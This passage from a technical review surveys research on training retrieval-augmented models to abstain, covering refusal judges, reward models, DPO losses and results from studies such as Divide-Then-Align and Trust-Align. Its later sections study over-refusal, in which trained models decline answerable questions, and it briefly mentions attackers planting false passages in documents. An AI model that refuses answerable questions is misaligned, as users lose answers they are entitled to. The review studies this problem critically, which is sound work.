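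Xu and colleagues suggest that general fine-tuning as a judge may have caused the poor results on justified refusals. SFRJudge and Skywork-Critic, both fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 70B, were better than the original model at preferring answers on answerable questions but worse at preferring refusals on unanswerable ones. Self-taught Evaluator, which started from the same model, got slightly worse at both.

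Pairs chosen by such judges would mostly push a model towards over-answering. Running each comparison in both orders and discarding inconsistent verdicts would help, but o1's 48.4% isn't enough to tell by how much, because the remaining 51.6% includes both verdicts that changed with the order and verdicts that were wrong both times. The filter would remove the first kind, losing only some data, but would leave the second kind in the training set.

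Xu and colleagues gave the judge only the criterion relevant to each part of the benchmark instead of the full list. This improved results slightly overall, with the largest gains on conciseness and unanswerable refusals. Combining three judges by majority vote rarely beat the best of the three, and having one judge vote ten times made little difference. Agreement among the judges was also low. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, barely exceeded 0.2 even on the best part of the benchmark.

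### RAGferee: training a judge on refusals

If ordinary preference data teaches judges to favour answers, adding justified refusals to that data should help. Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues tested this idea in *RAGferee* (September 2025) by training reward models on 4,000 pairs, some with an abstention as the chosen response.

Coman and colleagues started with MS MARCO, a collection of about 800,000 search queries with ten short passages each. 38% of the queries were already marked as having no answer, but they removed these as too easy. For the rest, they tried to match each passage to its full document in another collection. If they couldn't match a passage that had contributed to the answer, they marked the query as unanswerable. The remaining documents were often on topic but lacked a key passage, which made abstaining harder to get right.

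They selected 45,000 answerable and 5,000 unanswerable queries, balanced by subject, difficulty and other features. Several open models then wrote responses, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled each one on whether it abstained properly, addressed the query and was factual according to the documents. The rules for choosing pairs were:

| Query | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Addresses the query and is factual | Fails to address the query, or addresses it with unsupported claims |
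| Unanswerable | Abstains | Attempts an answer |

The resulting dataset had 5,000 pairs, of which 500 had an abstention as the chosen response. Coman and colleagues used 4,000 pairs for training and divided the rest between development and testing. If the split kept the same proportions, the reward models were trained on only about 400 pairs in which the abstention was preferred.

Each reward model reads the query, the documents and one response, and returns a single number. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the chosen response is better:

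P(chosen is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(chosen score − rejected score)).

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, for example, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the model to raise this probability across the pairs.

A reward model scores each response separately, so the order can't affect the result. It needs to be right only once, and random choice gives 50% instead of 25%. On the refusal parts of ContextualJudgeBench, the reward models scored as follows:

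| Reward model | Training pairs | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 20B | 2.4 million | 84.4% | 31.2% |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 80,000 | 92.8% | 8.0% |
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 80,000 | 88.8% | 23.2% |
| RAGferee, Qwen 2.5 7B | 4,000 | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| RAGferee, Mistral Nemo 12B | 4,000 | 92.0% | 82.8% |
| RAGferee, Mistral Small 24B | 4,000 | 92.4% | 81.6% |

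The three general-purpose models scored far below chance on unanswerable questions, which means they systematically ranked unsupported answers above refusals. The RAGferee models were much better at favouring justified refusals and just as good at rejecting needless ones. This is good evidence that a judge's bias towards answers comes at least partly from its training data and that a small number of suitable pairs can reduce it.

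Coman and colleagues also found that training the reward models on responses without documents lowered overall accuracy from 70–75% to 52–57%. The best RAGferee model scored 75.2% overall, 15.5 points above the best earlier reward model. This score isn't comparable with o1's 55.3%, because o1 had to pick the right response in both orders of presentation.

The method for creating unanswerable queries could introduce label errors, because one unmatched passage was enough to mark a query as unanswerable even if another document contained or implied the answer. Coman and colleagues didn't check DeepSeek-V3's labels against human judgements. They also haven't used the reward models to train a generator, so it isn't clear whether better rankings lead to better abstention.

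### An earlier benchmark with very different results

The same general-purpose reward models had looked much better on *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,485 preference pairs for RAG published in December 2024. One subset tests abstention with questions whose retrieved passages lack enough information. Four commercial models, including GPT-4o, scored responses from 24 RAG models. Jin and colleagues removed prompts on which the four models' scores varied too much and paired responses whose average scores differed by one to two points.

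The best of the 45 judges and reward models reached 84.8% on the abstention subset. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75.8%, while GPT-4o-mini was close to chance at 51.8%. Four reward models appear in both sets of results, and for them random choice gives 50% on either benchmark:

| Reward model | RAG-RewardBench, abstention | ContextualJudgeBench, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 8.0% |
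| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 82.9% | 23.2% |
| InternLM2 7B | 66.4% | 12.4% |
| InternLM2 20B | 71.4% | 31.2% |

The most likely explanation is that the two benchmarks test different comparisons. ContextualJudgeBench always pairs a refusal with an answer. Jin and colleagues selected pairs by score, so a pair could contain two abstentions of different quality or two answers. A reward model could do well on such pairs without ever preferring an abstention to an answer.

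Coman and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about the older benchmark, RAG-RewardBench. When they removed the passages from the whole benchmark, the general-purpose reward models lost only three to five points, and their own RAGferee models improved. They conclude that the benchmark mostly measures general preferences between responses. They had an interest in finding a fault, because their models had scored worse on it than the general-purpose ones, but the small effect of removing the passages supports their view. They didn't report results for the abstention subset separately.

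A developer choosing a judge for abstention training should therefore test it on direct comparisons between an abstention and an answer. Benchmarks labelled "RAG" or even "abstention" may not measure how well a judge makes these comparisons.

### Deciding the place of abstentions by rule

Results from 2026 cover open models but not that year's flagships. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen 3.5 family. Before further training, the models were only slightly better than chance on ContextualJudgeBench. After DPO on 1,600 of the benchmark's pairs, Ministral-8B improved on the remaining pairs, most of all on refusal.

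These scores can't be compared with o1's 55.3%. For most of the models, Franzone and colleagues calculated the probability the model assigned to each response and counted the more probable one as its preference, rather than asking for a verdict, so chance was 50%. o1's result from 2025 also doesn't indicate how well the flagship models of autumn 2026 would judge.

ContextualJudgeBench takes its answerable questions from one dataset, with contexts averaging 1,444 tokens, and its unanswerable ones from another, with contexts averaging 418. A model trained on these pairs could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking the evidence, as happened when Zhang and colleagues trained on mismatched data. However, training on these pairs also improved performance on legal questions, where each question appears both with and without its evidence, so the models probably learned something more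 general as well.

Calculating preferences from probabilities can also favour abstentions because they are short. The usual method adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Each is negative, so longer responses tend to score lower. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 12-token abstention scores −6 and a 60-token answer scores −30, whatever the retrieved passages contain. Franzone and colleagues divided by length when they scored responses on their legal benchmark, which removes this advantage.

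The benchmark uses 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question comes with three contexts that include the supporting passage and three that don't. The contexts without it also exclude every other passage from the same topic section, since those could contain clues. Four models with 14 to 744 billion parameters responded to all six versions of each question.

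A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled whether each response attempted an answer or abstained. It checked attempted answers for faithfulness to the passages, and for correctness and completeness against the reference answer. A fixed rule turned the labels into pairs:

- With the supporting passage present, an attempt beats an abstention. Between two attempts, faithfulness counts first, then correctness, then completeness.
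- With the supporting passage removed, an abstention beats an attempt, and nothing else counts.

The judge only has to recognise an abstention, because the way the context was built already determines whether the evidence is sufficient. This is much easier than judging sufficiency. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs from other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same preference direction and only 1.2% reversed. Xu and colleagues found low agreement, but they used different data and a different measure. The simpler task here probably explains part of the contrast.

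The choice of rule changes which response wins, as two of the earlier examples show. The results below come from applying each rule by hand to a choice between one abstention and one correct answer.

| Rule | Copper armor, evidence missing: "4" or abstain? | Library hours, answer implied: "7 pm" or abstain? |
|---|---|---|
| ConsJudge: compare with the gold answer | "4" | "7 pm" |
| ContextualJudgeBench: judge refusal from the passages | Abstain, if the judge notices the gap | "7 pm", if the judge makes the inference |
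| Legal rule: use the known state of the evidence | Abstain | "7 pm" |

The legal rule gives the right result in both cases, but only because the developer already knows whether the evidence is there. For real search results, the developer would have to rely on a sufficiency label, which is sometimes wrong. A sensible approach would use the label to decide between answering and abstaining, and use a ranking judge only to compare one answer with another, or one abstention with another.

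None of these rules properly accounts for uncertainty flags. The legal rule would probably treat the flag that gives the reading room's closing time and says the lending desk's hours are missing as an attempt, so a bare abstention would rank above it if the developer had labelled the evidence insufficient. Under ConsJudge, a response that correctly guessed the desk's hours would rank above it on completeness. To rank the flag first, the judge would need to penalise unsupported claims, then reward every detail the passages support, and then reward naming what is missing.

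## What training on the pairs does to the model

DPO, the usual loss for preference training, can fall even while a proper abstention becomes less likely, so developers often add a second loss that raises the abstention's probability. In tests on models from 2023 to 2025, training with both losses replaced many wrong answers with abstentions. Supervised training on the chosen responses accounts for much of that effect. The habit of abstaining carries over to new material better than the ability to tell when to answer.

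### The DPO loss

DPO uses two copies of the model. One changes during training, and the other, called the reference model, stays frozen as it was at the start. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, give a loss for one pair that can be written as

loss = −log σ(β × [gain(chosen) − gain(rejected)])

gain(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

- x is the question with its passages, and y is a response.
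- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the whole response.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the frozen model. A response's gain is therefore positive if training has made it more probable.
- β sets how much a given change counts. The product of β and the difference between the two gains is the margin.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, as in the reward models described earlier. Taking −log gives a loss close to zero when the margin is large.

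Take the copper horse armor pair, in which an abstention is preferred to "8 armor points". With β at 0.1, two possible results of training are:

| | Log probability of abstention | Log probability of wrong answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −6 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Result A | −12 | −10 | 0.1 × (8 + 4) = 1.2 | 0.263 |
| Result B | −22 | −24 | 0.1 × (−2 + 18) = 1.6 | 0.184 |

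Result B has the lower loss, although the abstention is now only about a seventh as likely as before training, because the probability of the wrong answer fell by an even larger factor. The probability removed from these two responses has to go to other responses, which could include "5 armor points".

Result A isn't a complete success either. The abstention is about 3,000 times as likely as before, but the wrong answer is still seven times as likely as the abstention. The loss measures change from the reference model, so it can be low even when the wrong response is still more likely than the right one.

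With a larger β, smaller changes to the model are enough to reduce the loss, so the model stays closer to its starting point. With β at 0.5, result A would have a margin of 6 and a loss of only 0.002, so further training on it would change the model little.

### The two extra losses in Divide-Then-Align

Sun and colleagues observed the problem in result B in their own training runs, where DPO tended to lower the probability of rejected responses instead of raising that of chosen ones. They added a supervised fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss. The added loss is minus the log probability of the chosen response, which is 12 for result A and 22 for result B. With the weight of 1 that they used, the combined losses are 12.263 and 22.184, so result A is now clearly better.

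The third loss trains a small extra output to predict which of the four quadrants a question belongs to, based on whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it. If the output gives the correct quadrant a probability of 70%, the loss is −log 0.7, or 0.36. This loss has a weight of 0.5 and is meant to help the model recognise the limits of its knowledge.

The paper prints its DPO loss without the reference model. Taken literally, that formula compares the two log probabilities directly, which would give result A a margin of −0.2 and a loss of 0.80. It would also put the fixed abstention sentence at a disadvantage against a shorter wrong answer because of its length. Sun and colleagues call their loss the standard one, so the omission may be only in the notation.

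Leaving out the reference model can make little difference. Song and colleagues trained on their Trust-Align pairs with both DPO and SimPO, a loss that doesn't use a reference model. On ASQA, Llama 2 7B scored 67.3 overall with SimPO and 67.5 with DPO, while Llama 3 8B scored 66.9 with SimPO and 69.2 with DPO.

### Removing one part at a time

Sun and colleagues tested the parts of their method on RAAT, a tuned version of Llama 2 7B. Accuracy counts both correct answers and proper abstentions, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

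| Training | Accuracy | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Abstention F1 | Abstained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT, before this training | 46.2% | 0% | – | 0 | 0% |
| Full method | 64.1% | 65.0% | 61.7% | 63.3 | 36% |
| No DPO loss | 52.4% | 78.6% | 43.1% | 55.7 | 62% |
| No supervised loss | 37.1% | 3.5% | 76.6% | 6.7 | 2% |
| No classification loss | 63.1% | 62.4% | 62.7% | 62.6 | 34% |
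| No wrong answers of one kind (WA1) | 61.8% | 48.4% | 71.2% | 57.6 | 23% |
| No wrong answers of the other kind (WA2) | 61.5% | 52.4% | 68.2% | 59.3 | 26% |
| No wrong answers of either kind | 58.2% | 38.5% | 80.6% | 52.1 | 16% |

Without the supervised loss, the model almost never abstained, and its accuracy fell nine points below where it had started. It gave more wrong answers than before any of this training. That is what one would expect if probability had moved away from both responses in many pairs, as in result B, but the paper doesn't report the probabilities that would confirm it. (Its prose gives the fall in accuracy as 63.7% to 38.8%. In the table, those are the figures for answer recall with and without the DPO loss.)

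Without the DPO loss, the model abstained on 62% of all questions, and more than half of those abstentions were needless. Much of DPO's effect here was therefore to reduce abstention. Three of the four quadrants include pairs in which the rejected response is an abstention, and supervised training on the chosen responses alone leaves those rejected responses out.

The two kinds of wrong answer are those the model gave with the passages and those it gave without them. Removing only one kind had a smaller effect than removing both, so the model seems to learn partly different things from each. The classification loss added one point of accuracy, which could easily be chance in a single training run.

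Supervised training is also a stronger alternative than the table suggests. Sun and colleagues trained RAAT on the same data with the supervised loss alone, then put three worked examples in the prompt, including one that showed a proper abstention. Accuracy reached 59.7% and abstention F1 reached 57.9. The full method still scored 4.4 and 5.4 points higher, respectively, but a developer could get most of the improvement without preference training.

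Training on 5,000 pairs gave competitive results, but training on 10,000 gave worse ones, which Sun and colleagues attribute to noise in the larger set. Cutting the data to a fifth also made results much worse. If noise caused the drop at 10,000 pairs, checking the labels would help more than collecting further pairs.

### What Divide-Then-Align gained and lost

The main results, from May 2025, cover two Llama 2 models from 2023 and one Llama 3 model from 2024. Other researchers had already tuned each one for retrieval, the 7B model with RAAT, the 13B model with Ret-Robust and the 8B model with ChatQA. The 3,000 test questions came from the same three datasets as the training pairs.

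Published accuracy counts correct answers and proper abstentions together, so it doesn't show how each one changed. The table instead gives each outcome as a share of all questions. The last column includes correct guesses on questions that neither source could support. Some rows don't total 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Correct answer | Proper abstention | Needless abstention | Wrong or unsupported answer |
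|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before | 46% | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B, after | 42% | 22% | 14% | 22% |
| Llama 2 13B, before | 52% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Llama 2 13B, after | 49% | 15% | 9% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 43% | 3% | 1% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B, after | 46% | 20% | 12% | 22% |

Wrong answers fell by about half or more in all three models, and the number of correct answers changed little. This is an improvement wherever a wrong answer is worse than an abstention. Almost all of the rise in accuracy comes from abstaining, so a service that gave no credit for abstentions would hardly benefit.

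Sun and colleagues compared Divide-Then-Align training with several ways of deciding whether to keep an answer after the model had produced it. These included asking the model whether its own answer was true, checking for low-probability tokens, and sampling ten answers and abstaining if they differed too much. They also tried putting worked examples in the prompt. The highest accuracy from any of these methods was 51.4% for the 7B model, 53.9% for the 13B model and 50.1% for the 8B model, compared with 64.1%, 64.8% and 65.5% for Divide-Then-Align.

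Training made Llama 2 7B worse at using its passages. When only the passages contained the answer, the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 61.7% to 52.8%. Abstention training seems to be the cause, because the share was 64.0% when Sun and colleagues left out every pair that preferred an abstention. The same measure rose slightly in the other two models, from 44.5% to 45.5% in the 13B model and from 46.8% to 48.9% in Llama 3 8B. Both had started at a much lower level, so their scores had less room to fall.

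### Trust-Align against FRONT and against supervised training

Song and colleagues trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested each on three datasets. They mainly compare their method with FRONT, an earlier method that trains models to cite their sources more accurately. The results for Llama 3 8B follow, with FRONT first in each pair.

| Test set | Answerable questions | Answered | Answering or abstaining | Correct answers | Citations |
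|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64.3% | 99.1% / 56.4% | 41.6 / 65.5 | 62.3 / 53.9 | 66.1 / 88.3 |
| QAMPARI | 29.5% | 100% / 22.4% | 22.8 / 70.7 | 13.5 / 35.4 | 20.4 / 58.8 |
| ELI5 | 20.7% | 99.5% / 15.5% | 17.9 / 63.6 | 19.0 / 20.8 | 44.7 / 50.2 |

Trust-Align's overall score, the average of the last three columns, was higher than FRONT's by 12.6 points on ASQA, 36.0 on QAMPARI and 17.7 on ELI5. But FRONT wasn't designed to teach refusal, and most questions in two of the three sets should be refused. A model that abstained on every ELI5 question would score 44.2 for choosing correctly between answering and abstaining, far above FRONT's 17.9. The large gaps therefore show mainly that a model has to be taught to abstain. The improvement in citations is better evidence of a gain in quality, though Song and colleagues score citations only on the questions each model answers.

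Trust-Align beat all the baselines in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B on ELI5, where FRONT scored 46.3 and Trust-Align 45.0, though FRONT answered only 57.6% of the questions. On ASQA, Qwen 2.5 7B already scored 62.9 when prompted with just an instruction to refuse and two worked examples, compared with 68.3 after Trust-Align. Llama 3 8B, prompted the same way, answered only 1.5% of the ASQA questions. How much the training helps therefore depends a great deal on how well the original model follows instructions.

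Learning to prefer correct answers through DPO did not also teach these models to abstain. When Song and colleagues removed every unanswerable question from the training set, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both answered 100% of the ASQA questions. Their overall scores fell from 67.5 to 56.1 and from 69.2 to 59.0, respectively. When Sun and colleagues left out the pairs that preferred abstention, their model never abstained either.

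The comparison with supervised training is more useful for judging the pairs themselves. It used the same chosen responses but ignored the rejected ones. DPO had the higher overall score in 26 of 27 combinations, the exception being Llama 3.2 1B on ASQA. Most of that lead came from citations, which improved by an average of 4.8 points. The score for answering or abstaining improved by only 0.6 points on average and got worse in 10 of the 27 combinations. (Both averages are calculated from the published table.)

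Learning from rejected responses through the DPO loss raised abstention F1 by 7.6 points in Divide-Then-Align, but the benefit in Trust-Align was close to zero. This is probably because supervised training had made the Divide-Then-Align model abstain far too often, which DPO could correct. The supervised version of Trust-Align's Llama 3 8B already answered 69.0% of the ASQA questions, close to the 64.3% that were answerable. Muhamed and colleagues also found that OLMo-2 refused better after DPO, but they used general-purpose pairs.

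### How far the gains carry to other material

Sun and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. They describe this as a shift in distribution, which suggests they didn't retrain the model on biomedical pairs, though they don't state this outright. Accuracy rose from 46.8% for RAAT to 56.6%, compared with 50.7% for the original Llama 2 7B before any tuning for retrieval. Abstention F1 was 54.5. Answer recall, the share of answerable questions that the model answered correctly, fell from 72.6% to 59.1%. Abstention carried over to medical questions, but the model lost more correct answers than it had on general-knowledge questions.

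HotpotQA's multi-hop questions allow a cleaner comparison, because Sun and colleagues tested both a model trained on their usual three datasets and one trained on HotpotQA itself.

| Training data | Accuracy | Answer recall | Abstention recall | Abstention precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT, no abstention training | 26.7% | 44.3% | 0% | – |
| Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions | 48.8% | 30.4% | 76.7% | 54.0% |
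| HotpotQA | 59.8% | 52.0% | 71.5% | 76.9% |

Both trained models abstained on most of the questions that called for it. But the model that had never trained on HotpotQA also abstained on roughly 43% of the answerable questions, compared with 14% for the one that had (both figures are calculated from the published rates). The model without HotpotQA training had learned to abstain when a question looked difficult, but it was much worse at recognising when combined passages supported an answer. A developer with technical or multi-step questions should therefore include such questions in the training pairs.

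Trust-Align tested transfer on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists in various fields. The trained Llama 3 8B scored 54.9 overall, compared with 37.3 for FRONT and 54.7 for GPT-4 with two worked examples in its prompt. But it answered only 16.4% of the questions. Judging by the scores of models that answered everything, about 31% were answerable, so it answered at most about half of the answerable questions. Llama 3.2 3B answered even fewer, 7.2% of the total.

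Song and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the chosen responses, without DPO. On ExpertQA, its overall score rose from 51.2 to 53.8, and its score for deciding whether to answer or abstain rose from 64.4 to 71.7. The share of questions it answered fell from 66.1% to 36.8%, and its score for correct answers fell from 42.6 to 28.9. Even in a more capable model, abstention improved while answers became less complete. The overall score gives these two scores equal weight, which many users wouldn't.

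The most impressive result in the Divide-Then-Align paper is on ConFiQA, a dataset in which some passages have been altered to support a false answer. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 81.2%, and abstention F1 reached 81.1. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to attackers who plant false passages in a company's documents.

That conclusion goes too far. The model was trained on 4,500 ConFiQA examples and tested on 1,500 more from the same dataset, so it could have learned to spot how the dataset's creators altered the text. An attacker would write false passages differently. The result also depends on treating every altered passage as useless, but a company whose new policy contradicts what the model learned in training would want the model to use that policy. A better experiment would train the model on false passages from one source and test it on those from another, with genuine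 updates mixed in.

### Reruns on newer models

Shin and colleagues reran Divide-Then-Align in April 2026 as a baseline for their method, ERA. They used Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, and Qwen3-8B-Base, from 2025, on the same three question sets. The table shows their results beside the original ones.

| Model and study | Answer F1 | Correct when only the passages have the answer | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Abstention F1 |
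|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Sun and colleagues | 65.8 | 48.9% | 67.9% | 61.8% | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Shin and colleagues | 51.6 | 32.2% | 59.6% | 48.1% | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Shin and colleagues | 42.2 | 31.9% | 47.6% | 56.6% | 51.7 |

Divide-Then-Align still had the best balance between answering and abstaining of the five baselines, so it again beat confidence scores and prompting. Its scores were considerably lower than in the original study, though. This could be largely because Shin and colleagues appear to have started from the base models, whereas Sun and colleagues started from models already tuned for retrieval. Shin and colleagues also had an interest in their own method winning. In their table, some F1 scores for another baseline don't match the precision and recall beside them, but those for Divide-Then-Align do.

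ERA keeps both the DPO and supervised losses but changes how much each pair counts. It uses the model's internal states to estimate separately whether the model's memory and the retrieved passages support an answer. It gives a pair more weight when the two estimates conflict and the passages seem reliable. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised abstention F1 from 53.3 to 60.7. On Qwen3, abstention F1 barely changed (51.7 to 52.0), but answer F1 rose from 42.2 to 57.3.

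Shin and colleagues then tested Qwen3 on questions about events listed on Wikipedia's pages for 2010 to 2025, some with altered news articles as passages. Divide-Then-Align abstained on many of the questions where it should have but answered few of the others correctly, and ERA's answer F1 was about twice as high. They argue that Divide-Then-Align had memorised patterns of refusal. The HotpotQA results are consistent with this, since the model also kept abstaining there on unfamiliar questions it could have answered.

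DeclineCraft, an independent test from October 2026, found a similar pattern in Trust-Align 3B, which abstained on nearly nine in ten unanswerable questions but attempted fewer than half of the answerable ones. Missing passages can't explain most of the abstentions on answerable questions, because the retriever usually found the right passage. Thakur and colleagues also tested Qwen3 4B, a general-purpose model of similar size. With thinking on, it abstained on 62.9% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 98.4% of the answerable ones. Qwen3 4B would probably be the better of the two for a service whose documents answer most questions.

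## How abstention training produces over-refusal

Abstention training can teach a model to decline questions it could answer, for two main reasons. The judge may label good passages as insufficient, so some pairs train the model to abstain when it should answer. The training set may also contain so many abstentions that the model learns to favour them regardless of what the passages contain. The amount of over-refusal a service should accept depends on how much a wrong answer would harm its users.

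### How label errors become over-refusal

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 questions with their passages, and 600 of them have sufficient evidence. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | Judge says sufficient | Judge says insufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Insufficient evidence | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

The judge labels 920 questions correctly, so its accuracy is 92%, close to that of the best judges in the human checks described earlier. But the developer builds the abstention pairs from the 440 questions labelled insufficient, and 60 of those (13.6%) actually have sufficient evidence. Only 20 of the other 560 labels (3.6%) are wrong.

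The share of wrong abstention pairs also depends on how often the search finds sufficient evidence. Suppose it did so for 900 of the 1,000 questions and the judge's error rates stayed the same, at 10% for sufficient evidence and 5% for insufficient. The judge would then label 185 sets of passages as insufficient, and 90 of those labels would be wrong. Almost half of the abstention pairs would therefore be wrong, although the judge's overall accuracy would still be 90.5%. A developer with a good search system could have a person check just those 185 questions instead of all 1,000.

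The effect also depends on which questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose 150 of the original 600 questions have evidence that is hard to interpret. If the judge's 60 mistakes were spread evenly, 10% of these hard questions would teach the model to abstain. If all 60 fell on the hard questions, 40% of the hard questions would do so, and none of the 450 easier ones would. The judge's accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second the model can learn to treat difficult passages as a reason to abstain.

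Models can abstain on answerable questions even without abstention training. When Itai and colleagues gave models long tables split into shuffled chunks, each with the table's header, the models often abstained even though the chunks together held the answer. Over-refusal also varied by language, with Claude Sonnet 4 over-refusing on 37.0% of the answerable questions in English but only 14.8% of the Japanese originals. A judge with similar weaknesses would pass them on to the trained model through its labels.

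### The share of abstention pairs

Sun and colleagues tested the second cause by varying the share of Divide-Then-Align's training questions for which abstention was the preferred response. They kept the training set at 5,000 pairs and left the mix of test questions unchanged. Abstention F1 rose until the share reached about 0.7, then fell because the model abstained too often. Each increase in the share also made the model worse at using good passages, measured on questions that only the passages could answer, and at correctly answering questions that only its memory could answer.

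Sun and colleagues attribute both declines to the shrinking share of answerable questions in the training data. The model was therefore already worse at answering at the share that produced the best abstention F1. But it also gave fewer wrong answers, so its answer F1 rose along with its abstention F1.

The best share, 0.7, was about twice the proportion of test questions that called for abstention, which was 34% for Llama 2 7B. It isn't a general rule, because Zhang and colleagues got their best results with about half the examples on each side.

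The kind of answerable question in the training data also affects over-refusal. Sun and colleagues retrained Llama 2 7B with one kind removed at a time. The over-refusal rates below are calculated from their published figures using their two-source rule, under which the model is also expected to answer from memory.

| Training questions left out | Over-refusal | Correct when only the passages have the answer | Correct when only the model knows it |
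|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 52.8% | 68.9% |
| Both sources have the answer | 27% | 43.9% | 57.1% |
| Only the model knows it | 32% | 44.5% | 47.9% |
| Only the passages have it | 23% | 45.6% | 72.1% |

Over-refusal rose in all three cases, most of all when the training data had no examples of answering from memory. It also rose when the data left out the easiest questions, which the model could answer from either source. These questions show the model when it doesn't need to abstain, though a developer might drop them because they seem to teach little.

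Label errors and a high share of abstentions make each other's effects worse. In the illustrative example, 44% of the labels are "insufficient". To raise that to 70%, the developer could keep all 440 of those questions and only 189 of the 560 labelled sufficient. The training set would still contain the 60 mislabelled hard cases, but only about 30 of the 90 that the judge labelled correctly. Two-thirds of the remaining hard cases would then train the model to abstain, up from 40%, even though the judge made no further mistakes.

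A low share of abstention examples can instead make a model abstain less. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 HotpotQA examples. In 400 of the examples with insufficient passages, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". The model abstained on 2.0% of test questions after training, down from 9.2% before. This is probably because only 44% of the source questions had sufficient passages, so about 720 examples with insufficient passages would have kept their original answers. The model would then have seen more examples of answering without enough evidence than of abstaining.

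### A banking assistant with 22% refusals

In *FinRAG-12B* (May 2026), Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues adjusted the share of refusal examples more finely for a banking assistant. They used supervised fine-tuning on Gemma 3 12B, without preference pairs. The refusal examples came from real banking conversations. Each combined a customer's question with passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, and the target response was "I don't know".

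They tried shares from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points and chose 22%. Above 26%, the model answered far fewer of the questions it should have.

The published counts, however, give 17,795 refusal examples out of 98,648, which is 18%. The 22% figure matches the ratio of refusals to all the other examples. Training also had two stages, and the refusals were all in the second, where they made up 46% of the data. A developer who simply mixed in 22% refusals would therefore not reproduce the original training.

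The order of training made a large difference in tests on 258 banking questions.

| Training data | Abstained on | Abstentions that were correct | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and synthetic data only | 0.4% | 0% | 0.972 |
| Internal banking data only | 17.4% | 53% | 0.913 |
| Everything mixed together | 46.5% | 39% | 0.706 |
| Everything, in two stages | 13.2% | 56% | 0.938 |

The last two rows use the same examples, so their overall share of refusals is the same, but the mixed version abstained more than three times as often. The share alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model will abstain.

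Even the two-stage model made many mistakes. About 15 of its roughly 34 abstentions were needless, and it also answered questions on which it should have abstained. The mixed version correctly abstained on about 47 questions, so at least that many warranted abstention. The two-stage model correctly abstained on only about 19, so its abstention recall was at most about 40%.

Katerenchuk and colleagues call their final model's 12.0% abstention rate well calibrated, compared with 4.3% for the original Gemma and 20.2% for GPT-4.1. But if a model should abstain on at least 18% of the questions, 12.0% is too low. GPT-4.1 probably over-refused somewhat, since its answer F1 was 0.900 against FinRAG's 0.936, but its overall abstention rate alone doesn't show this.

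### When training reduces over-refusal

Abstention training doesn't always make over-refusal worse. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (March 2026), Maniyar, Singh and Reddy used it to correct Llama 3.2 1B, a small 2024 model that was already too cautious.

The training set had 1,918 questions about Australian law. Each question appeared twice, once with the correct passage and once with a random passage from an unrelated document. With the correct passage, the reference answer was chosen and an abstention was rejected; with the random passage, the abstention was chosen and the reference answer was rejected. The test set had 150 other questions.

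| Condition | Abstained with the correct passage | Abstained with an unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an instruction to refuse | 53.2% | 87.3% |
| Prompt without that instruction | Almost never | Unclear |
| After DPO | 1.5% | 99.3% |

One needless abstention concerned a criminal appeal, *R v Gutierrez*. The passage gave a detailed timeline of the appellant's actions, but the model replied that the context was insufficient. After DPO, it listed the events in the right order. The model had learned from the preference pairs to answer from long, complicated evidence.

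The result without the refusal instruction is unclear because of how Maniyar and colleagues describe it. They report that the model "produces responses" to 79% of questions with unrelated passages, and treat this as a failure to abstain reliably. But their typical examples include "There is no information in the context that specifies the required details", which is an abstention in different words. The 79% therefore can't be read as a rate of over-answering. (The two percentages for correct passages also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 150, so some responses may be missing from those counts.)

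The results after DPO are impressive, but the task was easy because the unrelated documents were about different cases. A real search would more often return a passage from the right case that lacks the necessary detail. The developers also knew which passage was correct, so the training labels contained no judge errors. The study shows that DPO can reduce over-refusal when the labels are good and relevant passages are easy to tell from unrelated ones.

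When Maniyar and colleagues tested with passages from a real search, they measured only how similar the responses were to the reference answers. This similarity score rose from 0.848 to 0.866 when they combined DPO with a better retriever. They don't report how often the model abstained in that test.

### Training with only irrelevant passages

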